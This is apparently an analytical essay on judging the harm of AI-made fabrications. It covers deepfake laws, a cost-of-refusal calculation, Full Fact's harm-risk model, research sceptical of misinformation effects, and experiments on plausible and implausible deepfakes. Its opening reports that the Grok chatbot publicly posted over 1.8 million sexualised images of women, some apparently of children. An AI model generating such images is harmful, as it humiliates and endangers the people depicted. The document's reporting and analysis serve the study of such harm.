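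The sample was large enough to make the total statistically reliable. The figure for children implies only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. Both figures also depend on how accurately the images were classified. They count images rather than victims, and one woman may appear in many images. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports a separate New York Times estimate. Both analyses estimate that Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

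Grok posted these images from its own account in reply to public requests. Anyone who saw one there could tell it was AI-generated, so the average belief shift must have been close to zero, at least until people copied the images elsewhere. This is the strongest case for the explicitness view, because a rule based only on believability would have allowed nearly all of the images.

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people in images on 14 January, according to Newswav. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed people after that. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images remained on the platform.

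Several countries banned Grok, and others opened investigations. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, could fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever was greater. The European Commission also began an investigation, which was still open when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reviewed the company's conduct on 3 December 2026. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year, but none of its three reports had mentioned Grok. One had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

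### Laws that apply whether or not anyone was fooled

Lawmakers have largely accepted that sexual fabrications do harm even when they deceive no one. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is genuine or AI-made. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended harm or that publication caused it, and psychological harm is enough. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it.

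In England and Wales, it is an offence to share an image that shows, or appears to show, another person in an intimate state without their consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it an offence to create such an image of an adult. Platforms have duties too. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate deepfakes.

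The European Union has gone furthest in regulating the AI systems themselves. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to include a ban on "nudification", which took effect on 2 December 2026. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ban covers systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. When negotiators agreed the ban in May, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) noted that it also applied to general systems that reach the market without reasonable safety measures. A company can therefore break the law without setting out to make a nudification tool.

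None of these laws requires proof that a viewer believed the image was real, but all of them require the image to look realistic. The American law covers images that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic ones, the British offences cover images that look like photographs or films, and the EU ban covers "realistic" material. A crude cartoon of the finance manager might humiliate her and still fall outside all three.

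### What a reviewer can see

A rule is of little use unless the people and classifiers applying it can tell what it covers. A classifier can detect nudity from the image alone. A reviewer judging the expenses email would need to know whether the finance manager padded her claims, what her trustees already think of her, and whether the user means to send it to them. The user might even be the finance manager, drafting a genuine confession. Vergnolle argues that illegality is "least in doubt" for child sexual abuse material, so regulators who fail to enforce the law there can hardly expect to succeed with more contested content.

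A reviewer can also judge severity partly from the request. An accusation of child abuse is grave whoever hears it, and it can do great harm even if almost nobody believes it. If the claim reaches 100,000 people and convinces 1 in 1,000, then 100 people believe it, and it takes only one of them to attack the target. A cautious developer might therefore refuse to fabricate the gravest accusations, and not try to estimate who would believe them.

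But severity is harder to judge than nudity. In Yao and colleagues' study of hurricane and wildfire rumours, GPT-5.1 agreed with the human majority less often about how harmful a claim would be than about how believable it was. Those rumours were public and had a broad audience, and the believability of an email to five trustees would be much harder to judge. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that severity is always easier to judge than believability.

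The boundary of what counts as explicit is also unclear. Many Grok users asked for edits that put women in bikinis. Such edits may show no intimate parts, so some of the images that caused the outrage could fall outside the EU's ban. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the viewer, since, as Benn points out, certain features may be recognisable only to people who know that person well. Consent can't be determined from the image itself. A developer can assume there was none, but this is reasonable only if mistaken refusals do little harm.

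### The cost of mistakes

A wrong refusal blocks a legitimate request, and a wrong answer produces a harmful fabrication. Let r be the cost of the first and h the cost of the second. If a share q of requests of some kind is harmful, refusing them all is better than answering them all when qh is greater than (1 − q)r, which means when

q > r / (r + h)

Suppose, with invented figures, that each harmful fabrication does 20 times as much harm as each mistaken refusal. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 5 per cent. Nearly everyone who asks for a sexual picture of a named person lacks that person's consent, so say that 98 in 100 such requests are harmful. People ask for emails in a particular person's style for many ordinary reasons, such as drafting a letter for their manager to sign, so say that 2 in 100 of those are harmful.

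| Per 100 requests | Sexual picture of a named person | Email in a named person's style |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 98 | 2 |
| Cost of answering all | 1,960 | 40 |
| Cost of refusing all | 2 | 98 |

A blanket refusal is clearly right for the sexual pictures but wrong for the emails. The few legitimate requests for such pictures might come from adults who want images of themselves, or from film-makers whose actors have agreed. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the EU's ban, partly because sexual deepfakes have a "silencing effect" on women that limits their part in democratic life. They also warned that lawmakers had to design the ban so that it did not catch legitimate uses.

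Even clear rules need enforcement. A day after the EU's ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another prohibition or only more vigorous enforcement of its existing rules.

### Easier to forbid, but not necessarily worse

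In the table's calculation, every harmful fabrication does the same amount of harm, whether it is a picture or an email. Refusing the pictures and answering the emails is still the better policy, because the two kinds of request differ in how often they are legitimate. Bans on sexual fabrications by companies and lawmakers are therefore not evidence that these do more harm than believable ones. Kugler and Pace argue that American legislators can ban sexual deepfakes as they ban genuine intimate images, while victims of non-sexual deepfakes can probably rely only on defamation law. This legal difference is not evidence either, because it reflects constitutional limits on restricting speech as well as the harm to victims.

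Rini and Cohen recount a case that shows how much damage a fabrication can do without explicit content. In 2016 the governor of Jakarta, Basuki Tjahaja Purnama (known as Ahok), gave a speech criticising opponents who used religion for partisan ends. Someone posted a video of it with one word cut, so that Ahok seemed to criticise the Koran itself. After an enormous public outcry, he lost the governorship and went to prison for blasphemy.

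A defender of the view can answer that a reviewer judging by severity would have caught this case, since blasphemy is a grave accusation and a crime in Indonesia. But the reviewer would have needed to know the country, its laws and the audience, because the request itself would have been to remove one word from a recording of a politician's speech.

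## The case for judging harm by likely consequences

On the likely-consequences view, reviewers should always try to predict what an audience would do with a fabrication. They would have had to do this with the edited video of Ahok, for example. A false belief does harm only when enough people hold it and can act on it, so both believable and shocking fabrications can be harmless. The most detailed version of this view comes from fact-checkers, who have to choose which false claims to investigate because they see far more than they can cover.

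### The harm-risk model

Peter Cunliffe-Jones developed a harm-risk model at the University of Westminster by comparing 250 claims that fact-checkers had found false or misleading. Some had led to harm, while others that looked similar had not. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) defines harm as an "objectively verifiable" injury to the interests of a person, a group or society, such as illness, violence or damage to a business. The definition does not count a false belief, or brief fear or anger, as a harm in itself.

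The model sets two conditions for saying that a claim could do a particular harm. Earlier research must show that similar claims have contributed to that harm, and evidence about this claim, its audience and its setting must show that the harm could happen again. Requiring earlier research guards against speculation, but it also means the model would miss a new kind of harm until somebody had studied it.

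Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, worked with the university to apply the model to AI fakes, which now make up nearly a quarter of the claims it checks, according to its report *What's the harm?* (2026). Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues examined 112 fact checks, from January 2025 to March 2026, of claims that involved, or may have involved, AI. They asked four questions about each claim in a fixed order and stopped assessing a claim once it failed one.

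| Question | Claims ruled out | Claims left |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim substantively false? | 17 | 95 |
| Would acting on it matter? | 19 | 76 |
| Do enough people believe it? | 24 | 52 |
| Can the believers act on it, and do they have a motive to? | 6 | 46 |

So 46 claims had the potential to do some specific harm, and 66 had little or none.

A claim is narrowly inaccurate if its errors don't change what people understand. A news report may get the type of aircraft wrong but the crash and the death toll right. In January 2026, a fake picture showed the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in American custody. American forces had in fact detained him, so people who thought the picture was real were wrong only about the picture itself.

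Other claims are entirely false but give nobody a reason to do anything important. In March 2026, Full Fact checked fake pictures of Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, in a hospital bed. Sunak's seat in parliament was secure and no election was due, so a person who believed the pictures might at most have sent him good wishes. The same pictures could have lost him votes during an election campaign. A reviewer could not tell from the images alone which situation applied.

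The number of people who must believe a fabrication for it to do harm depends on the kind of harm. Many thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, which held that powerful people were abusing children beneath a Washington pizza restaurant, but only one believer was needed to attack the restaurant. A boycott needs tens of thousands of people to hurt a large company. An AI-generated video that seemed to show a giant cruise ship dumping human waste into the sea drew more than 1.8 million views. It would have had to change the behaviour of thousands of people to harm the cruise companies, and the replies were overwhelmingly sceptical.

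Fact-checkers judge whether people believed a claim mainly from what those people wrote and did in response. Without such evidence, they look at five features that tend to make a claim credible: its plausibility, how easy it is to take in, whether it repeats or fits a familiar story, its emotional impact, and how credible its source seems. Plausibility is therefore only one of several fallback clues to belief. Emotional impact is another, so a shocking claim may gain some credibility from the feelings it arouses. This complicates the argument that shock makes people suspicious.

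The model also allows for harm that does not depend on anyone believing the falsehood. Cunliffe-Jones found cases in which a falsehood damaged the mental health of people who had already suffered trauma, and others in which a false number entered a bureaucratic process and took effect there.

Even a fabrication that many people believe may do no harm. Many people believed an AI-generated video of Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in 2025, but most of them lived outside the storm's path and had no decisions to make about the storm. People in Dubai knew that a picture of the Burj Khalifa skyscraper on fire was fake, and the people abroad who were fooled could do little about a fire there.

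These results count against using either believability or audience size as the only test. Of the 66 claims with little or no potential for harm, 36 were ruled out before the question about belief. Some of those 36 probably convinced many people, and a rule based on believability alone would have flagged them. Of the 112 claims, 22 had at least a million views, and more than half of those 22 had little or no potential for harm. A fake video of the MP George Freeman changing parties had only about 2,000 views but came up in Parliament. However, the fixed order of the questions affects the counts, because a claim that failed an early question might also have failed a later one. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the last question would probably have ruled out more than six claims if it had come earlier.

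### Potential harm in a selective sample

The 46 claims had 78 potential consequences between them. Of these, 39 would affect all or much of society, 10 a particular group, and 8 individuals in general, such as the victims of a scam. In 20 cases the researchers could not estimate how many people the harm would affect. Only one would affect a specific person, Arsen Ostrovsky, who was injured in the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in December 2025. A fake image showed a man resembling him smiling while a woman applied fake blood to his face. The replies included antisemitic abuse and threats. The researchers judged that such abuse could have damaged his health but found no evidence that it had.

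In all 46 cases, "potential" means that the conditions for harm were present, not that harm occurred. Cunliffe-Jones says the model's predictions still need to be independently compared with real outcomes. CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* reports that University of Wisconsin-Madison researchers who studied a six-month trial thought the model could help fact-checkers concentrate on the most urgent claims. This is evidence that the model is useful for setting priorities, but it doesn't show that the predictions are right. The researchers also warned that such complex judgments could be inconsistent, and Full Fact's team reviewed its own findings to reduce this problem.

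The evidence about belief is also indirect. Cunliffe-Jones describes online reactions as reliable indicators of belief, but the study he cites was about predicting people's private traits from their digital records. People who comment on a video may be more sceptical than those who watch without commenting. If 1 in 1,000 viewers of the cruise-ship video silently believed it, that would be 1,800 people, which is probably too few to hurt a cruise company but far more than it would take to attack an individual.

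The 112 claims also do not represent AI fakes in general. Full Fact chooses claims that concern the public interest, have spread widely or have been flagged by Facebook and Instagram users. Politics featured in 71 of the 112, and 58 misrepresented what a prominent politician had done or thought. Only one concerned the actions of a private individual. Two consisted of text, both written by a chatbot. Full Fact was certain that AI was involved in 33 cases and almost certain in another 13. Like the counts of deepfakes found online, the sample contains nothing closely resembling the expenses email.

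The sample contained no sexual fakes either, and the model fits them poorly. Suppose everyone knows the sexual picture of the finance manager is fake. Her humiliation would count as harm under the model only if it were serious enough to affect her health or how she lives, and fact-checkers would have to look into her history to judge how vulnerable she was. De Ruiter and Benn would reply that the picture wrongs her however well she copes. A developer who adopted the likely-consequences view would have to reject that argument or keep a separate rule for sexual images.

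This view is also hard for an AI system to apply. Full Fact's team could read the public's reactions before judging a claim, but a system applying the same questions to a user's request would have to answer them before anyone had seen the fabrication.

### Why some researchers think the fears are exaggerated

If false beliefs so often have no consequences, AI fakes as a whole may do less damage than people fear. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) examined the worry that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personal. They argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. The internet already held far more of it than anyone read, and a small group of very active users consumed most of what was read. Everyone else would see few of the better fakes, because most people get their news from a few mainstream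 outlets. By one estimate they cite, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, applied the argument to elections, partly on the evidence that voters are hard to persuade by any means. Kalla and Broockman analysed 49 field experiments on American general elections, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on voters' choice of candidate. Another experiment showed about 1.7 million voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. If professional campaigns achieve so little with so many messages, one fake video is unlikely to achieve much more.

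Simon and Altay also cite a meta-analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. On average, people were good at telling true news from false, and they erred more by doubting true stories than by believing false ones. This need not contradict Levine's truth-default theory, since asking people to judge a news story itself triggers suspicion.

The rest of the evidence comes from the 2024 elections. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation during the UK general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. Meta reported that AI-generated content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during that year's elections. In the United States, it made up about 6 per cent of the examples collected by the News Literacy Project. During the British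 campaign, Full Fact's editor told Press Gazette that there were "relatively few signs" of deepfakes gaining traction (*Politicians' claims rather than AI fakes have kept UK election fact-checkers busy*).

The best-known apparent counterexample is a believable fake audio clip that went viral two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election. The clip seemed to implicate the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay consider the clip's effect unclear. They cite researchers who think that distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia explain both the result and the clip's popularity. On this account, the clip spread because it matched what many voters already thought, so it could do little to change their minds.

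### Replies to the sceptics

The counts from 2024 are now out of date. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports that Full Fact suspected AI in four of its fact checks from November 2024 and at least 27 from October 2025. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues calculate that AI featured in 24 per cent of Full Fact's checks during their study period, and that the figure would have been 8 per cent a year earlier. These figures weaken the argument that AI fakes are rare, but they do not affect the argument about persuasion. More fakes do not necessarily mean more harm, and Full Fact still finds misleading use of genuine information more common than outright fabrication.

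Another reply is that the sceptics have been counting the wrong thing. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of political communication in Taiwan and India, accepts that fewer deepfakes tried to deceive voters in 2024 than researchers had expected, but argues that the focus on deception has hidden a much wider range of uses and misuses. For example, a count of fakes that fooled people would leave out those meant to ridicule a politician.

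Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe one school of researchers who think misinformation has powerful effects, another who think its effects are close to nil, and a third who find effects from particular claims on particular audiences. Their model belongs to the third school and is compatible with a near-zero average effect. A claim that influences almost nobody can still do serious harm if the few people it does influence are in a position to act.

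The two sides disagree more directly about repetition. Many of the society-wide harms in the Full Fact study would come from gradual changes in attitude as people repeatedly met similar claims. For instance, one series of fakes seemed to show Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announcing airport toilet fees and a tax on Christmas decorations. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite experiments on repeated claims and a study of tabloid newspapers and Euroscepticism in England as evidence for such gradual effects. Simon and Altay doubt that the experiments apply to ordinary life. Repetition of Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them but Democrats less likely to, and repetition doesn't increase belief when people distrust the source. The Full Fact study doesn't settle the disagreement, because it could not determine whether the Starmer fakes changed anyone's views.

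The sceptics' conclusions are also narrower than their titles suggest. Simon and Altay write that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones, and they expect some people to keep using deepfakes to harass women, minorities and political opponents. Simon, Altay and Mercier warned that excessive alarm about misinformation could draw attention away from other problems, including identity theft, scams and non-consensual pornography, which harms women even when it doesn't spread widely. Their case is about public opinion, and they do not deny that a fabrication can ruin one person's life.

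### One believer can be enough

A fabrication can be disastrous for one person while barely changing the public's average belief. Suppose somebody posts the forged expenses email online and 100,000 people see it, including the five trustees. Each trustee's belief in the claim rises by 50 percentage points, and nobody else's changes. The average rises by 5 × 50 / 100,000, or 0.0025 percentage points, which no survey could detect, but the finance manager may still lose her job.

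The reasons voters are hard to influence mostly don't apply to her trustees. Voters have party loyalties and see hundreds of competing messages, while a trustee may know little about how the finance manager fills in her forms and receive only one message on the subject. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have a stronger effect where few other messages circulate, although they see no clear reason for it to outperform other content. They also consider attention the main obstacle, since a fake has no effect until people notice it. A forger who writes directly to the trustees largely avoids this obstacle, because they are likely to read a message about possible fraud by their own staff. Persuading her employer alone could also be enough to get her dismissed, while changing an election result almost always requires persuading many voters.

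A simple calculation shows how much difference it makes to reach the right person. If each of n viewers independently has a probability s of acting on a fabrication, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Suppose one viewer in a million would attack the target of a public fabrication, as one did in the Pizzagate case. The chance of an attack is then about 1 per cent with 10,000 viewers and 63 per cent with a million. Suppose also that an employer who receives a forged email has a 30 per cent chance of dismissing the target. An attack is worse than a dismissal, but the public fabrication would need about 357,000 viewers to make an attack as likely as the dismissal, which takes only one reader.

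In *Fake News*, Cunliffe-Jones argues that misinformation can do as much damage when it affects policymakers as when it affects the public. In 2000, very few South Africans had heard of the biologist Peter Duesberg's false theory that HIV does not cause AIDS. But their president, Thabo Mbeki, had heard of it, and according to Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, he changed the country's health policy as a result, with disastrous consequences. They also cite a report from 2025 that an AI-generated video about a coup in France had fooled an African leader into contacting the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

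For a private person, the one whose belief decides the outcome might be an employer, a landlord, a family court judge or a violent former partner. The expenses email passes all four of the model's questions even though its audience is tiny. It is false, and acting on it would matter. If the charity decides by majority vote, only three trustees need to believe it, and the trustees have the authority to dismiss her and a duty to protect the charity's money. If only her neighbours believed the email, it would probably fail the last question.

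The single-believer argument shows that such harm is possible, but not how often it happens. Most forged emails may fail because the recipient phones to check. Fact checks cover public claims and election studies measure large populations, so neither can be used to estimate the failure rate. Believability also still matters under this argument, but in a narrower sense. When one person's decision determines the harm, the likely consequences depend largely on whether that person believes the fabrication, however absurd or convincing it seems to everyone else.

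## What experiments show about plausibility, belief and damage to the target

If the believability view is right, viewers should accept plausible fakes more often than implausible ones, and the fakes they accept should damage the target more than the ones they reject. Experiments with faked videos of politicians support the first prediction. The second has much weaker support, because several fakes lowered opinions of politicians among viewers who doubted the footage.

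### Three faked speeches by Nancy Pelosi

Hameleers and colleagues tested the first prediction most directly. In July 2022, they showed each person in a representative sample of 601 Americans either a genuine video of Nancy Pelosi or one of three deepfakes. In the plausible deepfake, Pelosi said that Republicans and Democrats should come closer together, much as she had in real life. In one implausible deepfake she attacked her own party, and in the other she praised her opponents. A visual effects specialist made all three from the same footage, so they had the same background, length and tone of voice.

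The researchers asked participants only for their general thoughts about the video, because asking whether it was authentic might have made them suspicious. They judged from the written answers that 69.6 per cent of those who saw the plausible deepfake accepted it as authentic, compared with 38.5 per cent of those who saw an implausible one.

Of those who saw the plausible deepfake, 11.1 per cent doubted its authenticity or were sure it was fake, compared with 39.2 per cent of those who saw the implausible ones. About a fifth of each group expressed neither acceptance nor doubt, writing instead, for example, that they disliked Pelosi. Some of these people probably assumed the footage was real, so the acceptance figures may be too low.

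The odds ratio for this difference was 5.13, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.45 to 7.63. The plausible deepfake had about 125 doubters for every 1,000 other viewers, and the implausible ones had about 645, roughly five times as many. As a share of all viewers, doubters were about three and a half times as common for the implausible deepfakes.

Implausible words also seem to have made viewers examine the visuals more closely. Of the participants who saw an implausible speech, 41.8 per cent mentioned signs of manipulation, compared with 15.6 per cent for the plausible speech, although the same specialist had made both from the same footage. Viewers mentioned a mismatch with Pelosi's known views in 47.1 per cent of cases for the implausible speeches and 5.8 per cent for the plausible one. One viewer who rejected an implausible speech still called it a "pretty good fake". These results fit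 truth-default theory if an out-of-character statement triggers suspicion. Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to accept the videos.

The experiment compared one plausible speech with two very implausible ones and none in between. Almost every American voter also knows roughly what Pelosi thinks. Hameleers and colleagues suggest that viewers might be worse at spotting an implausible fake of a less familiar politician. A stranger watching a fake of the charity's finance manager would have no earlier statements to compare it with, though the manager's colleagues would.

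### Why the less credible fakes did more damage

The same team measured damage as well as credibility in *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants again saw plausible or implausible deepfakes of a prominent Democrat. Participants rated the plausible one as substantially more credible, but the implausible ones did more to lower their opinion of the politician. The two papers may share some American participants, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations that plausible fakes are more credible.

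The result on damage may not refute the view that credibility determines damage, even though that view predicts that the plausible deepfake would hurt the politician most. In the Pelosi experiment, the plausible speech was also the harmless one, so the speeches differed in severity as well as plausibility. A viewer who is completely convinced that Pelosi wants the parties to work together has little reason to think worse of her. If the plausible deepfake had a similar message, it could hardly have hurt the politician, even if viewers believed it.

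Suppose, with invented figures, that viewers who believe the speech lower their rating of Pelosi by 0.1 points for the plausible call for unity and by 1.5 points for the implausible attack on her own party, while other viewers don't change their ratings. With the acceptance rates from the first experiment, the average damage is 0.696 × 0.1 = 0.07 points for the plausible speech and 0.385 × 1.5 = 0.58 points for the implausible one. The implausible speech does about eight times as much damage, all of it through people who believed it. So greater damage from an implausible speech could be consistent with the believability view as well as its rivals.

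Hameleers and colleagues checked that participants rated the three Pelosi videos as similar in negativity and emotion, which rules out the explanation that one speech sounded angrier. The videos may still have differed in severity, since a loyal Democrat might consider even a politely worded attack on the party a betrayal.

A better experiment would use four videos, for example of a town's mayor. In the two harmless videos, the mayor would announce longer library hours (plausible) or promise to pay every resident's rent (implausible). In the two damaging videos, the mayor would admit to giving a contract to a cousin (plausible) or to selling the town's drinking water to a foreign army (implausible). Before showing any videos, the researchers would ask a separate group how much each claim, if true, would lower their opinion of the mayor, and adjust the two damaging claims until the answers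 matched. Any remaining difference in damage between those two videos would be due to plausibility.

This design works for misconduct but less well for political opinions. Praise for Republicans damages a Democratic leader because it is out of character, and the same words from a Republican would do no harm. Experimenters therefore cannot make such statements plausible without also making them much less severe.

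### Lower ratings from viewers who doubt the video

*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026) tested fakes that were implausible and damaging. According to PsyPost, more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands took part over a week in 2021. The American deepfake showed Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extremist speech against immigration.

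Participants found both deepfakes far less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinions of the two politicians still fell. Opinions fell most among people who had previously supported the politician. Those who already disliked Pelosi or Buma had little room to lower their ratings. The videos did not change participants' views on the issues. Americans who saw the Pelosi deepfake, for example, did not become more sympathetic to the riot.

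This drop in ratings may still depend on belief, because a viewer who thinks a video is probably fake can give it some chance of being real. Suppose a supporter would lower their rating of Pelosi by 4 points if they were certain she had praised the rioters, but they think there is a 15 per cent chance that she did. If they lower their rating in proportion, it falls by 0.6 points. A severe claim can therefore do noticeable damage among people who mostly disbelieve it.

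The fact-check results are harder to explain this way. Participants who read a point-by-point correction straight after the video were even less likely to believe the footage, but the correction did not repair the politician's reputation. If the damage had come entirely from belief, a fall in belief should have undone some of it. Belief may have already been so low that the corrections could reduce it only slightly. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a non-sexual fabrication can do harm that doesn't depend on people believing it.

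The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, which makes it fairly minor for a politician with years until the next election. But some decisions can't wait a week, and others can't easily be reversed. If the finance manager's trustees suspend her two days after receiving a forged recording, it won't help her much that their opinion of her would have recovered a few days later.

### Fakes that persuade people who know they are fake

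In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) looked separately at people who said they knew a video was fake. In their first two experiments, American participants read about John Carter, a fictional local official, and watched what looked like secret footage of him in a bar, admitting he had taken a bribe. An actor performed the genuine version, and the researchers made a deepfake by swapping in another actor's face. In a control version, slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

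Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning that it was impossible to say. Before the video, some read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video had been flagged as one. The second experiment, with 275 people, gave these averages:

| Video | Warning | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|---|
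| Confession drowned out | None | −0.29 |
| Genuine | None | 2.18 |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 |
| Deepfake | General | 0.73 |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control video, almost exactly as much as the genuine confession did. The specific warning reduced that increase by 1.52 points, or about 63 per cent.

Disbelief in the warning may explain some of the deepfake's influence, but not all of it. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the specific warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, yet 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. Only 12 per cent of the control group thought him guilty based on the video they saw. People who saw the deepfake with a warning also considered Carter much less suitable for public office than the control group did.

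A third experiment, with 223 British participants, used a video made with newer generative AI. In it, a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, seemed to confess that someone had seen her eating a burger. Of the 30 people who read the specific warning and agreed that the video was fake, half still used it as evidence that the story was true.

This may be less irrational than it looks. The warning told participants that the video was doctored, but not that Carter was innocent. They knew almost nothing else about him, whereas a real official would have colleagues, a record in the job and a chance to reply. Carter and his story were also fictional, so some participants may have assumed that the video was there to tell them what happened. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations.

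Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, partly addressed this objection with a warning that the video's content was "likely to be false". In two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK, participants read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then saw a deepfake of a woman on a podcast saying she had recognised the driver as a local politician, Christian Whittaker. The warning reduced judgments of Whittaker's guilt, but they stayed well above those of people who never saw the video.

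In the second experiment, a voiceover also introduced the artificial witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The video still made Whittaker look guiltier when viewers heard she was the socialite and were warned that it was probably fake. Its effect was about half as large as with the doctor and no warning.

The result surprised Spearing and colleagues, because in earlier research corrections had often eliminated the effect of false accusations on people's impressions of someone. They suggest that the results differ because earlier studies mostly used several vague descriptions of a person's behaviour, while theirs used an accusation about one event. If readers discard the accusation against Whittaker, they no longer know who drove the car, and they may prefer a doubtful answer to none. The same could happen at the charity. If the travel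 budget really is overspent, the forged email offers an explanation, and the trustees may keep considering that explanation even after an expert has told them that the email is fake.

The experiments with Carter and Whittaker appear to differ from the one with Pelosi and Buma in whether the harm depended on belief. Viewers of the Buma deepfake seem to have thought worse of him without believing that he held extremist views. Some participants who knew that Carter's confession was fake still believed he took a bribe, so the harm to him is belief-dependent under the definitions used here. A developer who labels every video as AI-generated would therefore prevent only some belief-dependent harm.

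Bribery by a local official, a vegan's lapse and a hit-and-run are also fairly ordinary misdeeds, and none of the videos was sexual or grotesque. An ordinary accusation can evidently keep doing damage after viewers learn it is false, which weakens the assumption that only shocking fakes harm their targets when viewers aren't fooled.

### Questions, denials and hints

Wegner and colleagues (1981) found that an accusation can do damage without anyone asserting it. In *Incrimination Through Innuendo*, they had people read newspaper headlines about political candidates they didn't know. A headline that only asked whether a candidate had links to something disreputable gave readers a worse impression of the candidate than a neutral headline did. Even a headline that denied the link did some damage.

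Participants in Thorson's *Belief Echoes* (2016) read a damaging claim about a candidate and then learned that it was false. They accepted the correction but still rated the candidate lower than people who had never seen the claim. Thorson calls this effect a belief echo. It can arise because the bad impression outlasts belief in the claim, or because people reason that the accuser must have had grounds.

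An email with the question "Has anyone looked at her travel claims lately?" would use the same method as Wegner's headlines, and it contains no false statement for a fact-checker to refute. However, a hint is not always more effective than a plain lie. *Effective Ways of Casting Doubt?* (Schrijver, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in an experiment with 1,606 people in the Netherlands. Participants read an invented news article in which a fictional member of parliament either supported a university's report on nitrogen pollution, called its findings false or merely raised questions about them.

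Neither the false claim nor the questions made people more likely to reject the report's findings, and neither damaged the university's credibility. The only clear effect was on the politician's credibility, which the false claim lowered by 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. The questions lowered it by 0.14, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But readers who were the most right-wing, the most populist or the least educated considered the politician more credible after either kind of attack.

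Hinting had fewer drawbacks for the politician than lying, but it achieved no more. The comparison may not apply to the finance manager, because nitrogen pollution was the subject of a heated national debate and the target was an institution. Still, it is evidence against the idea that subtlety alone makes a falsehood persuasive.

Two other experiments give more support to the view that mild falsehoods do more harm. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart showed people a genuine political video with a false accusation against it. The accusations made the video less credible but did not change people's policy preferences, and the more extreme accusation was less believable than the milder one. PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* reports that Petrocelli and colleagues compared lies with "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's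 term for statements made without concern for whether they are true. People found it easier to dismiss a statement completely when they knew it was a lie than when they knew it was bullshit. On this evidence, a careless rumour about the finance manager might be harder to dismiss than a proven forgery.

### The same claim in different formats

The problem of severity largely disappears if every participant gets the same false claim and only the method of faking it changes. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler did this in *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people in Austria in 2023. They started with a real interview in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, stressed the importance of Christian values. The false claim was that she mainly welcomed Christian refugees to Europe.

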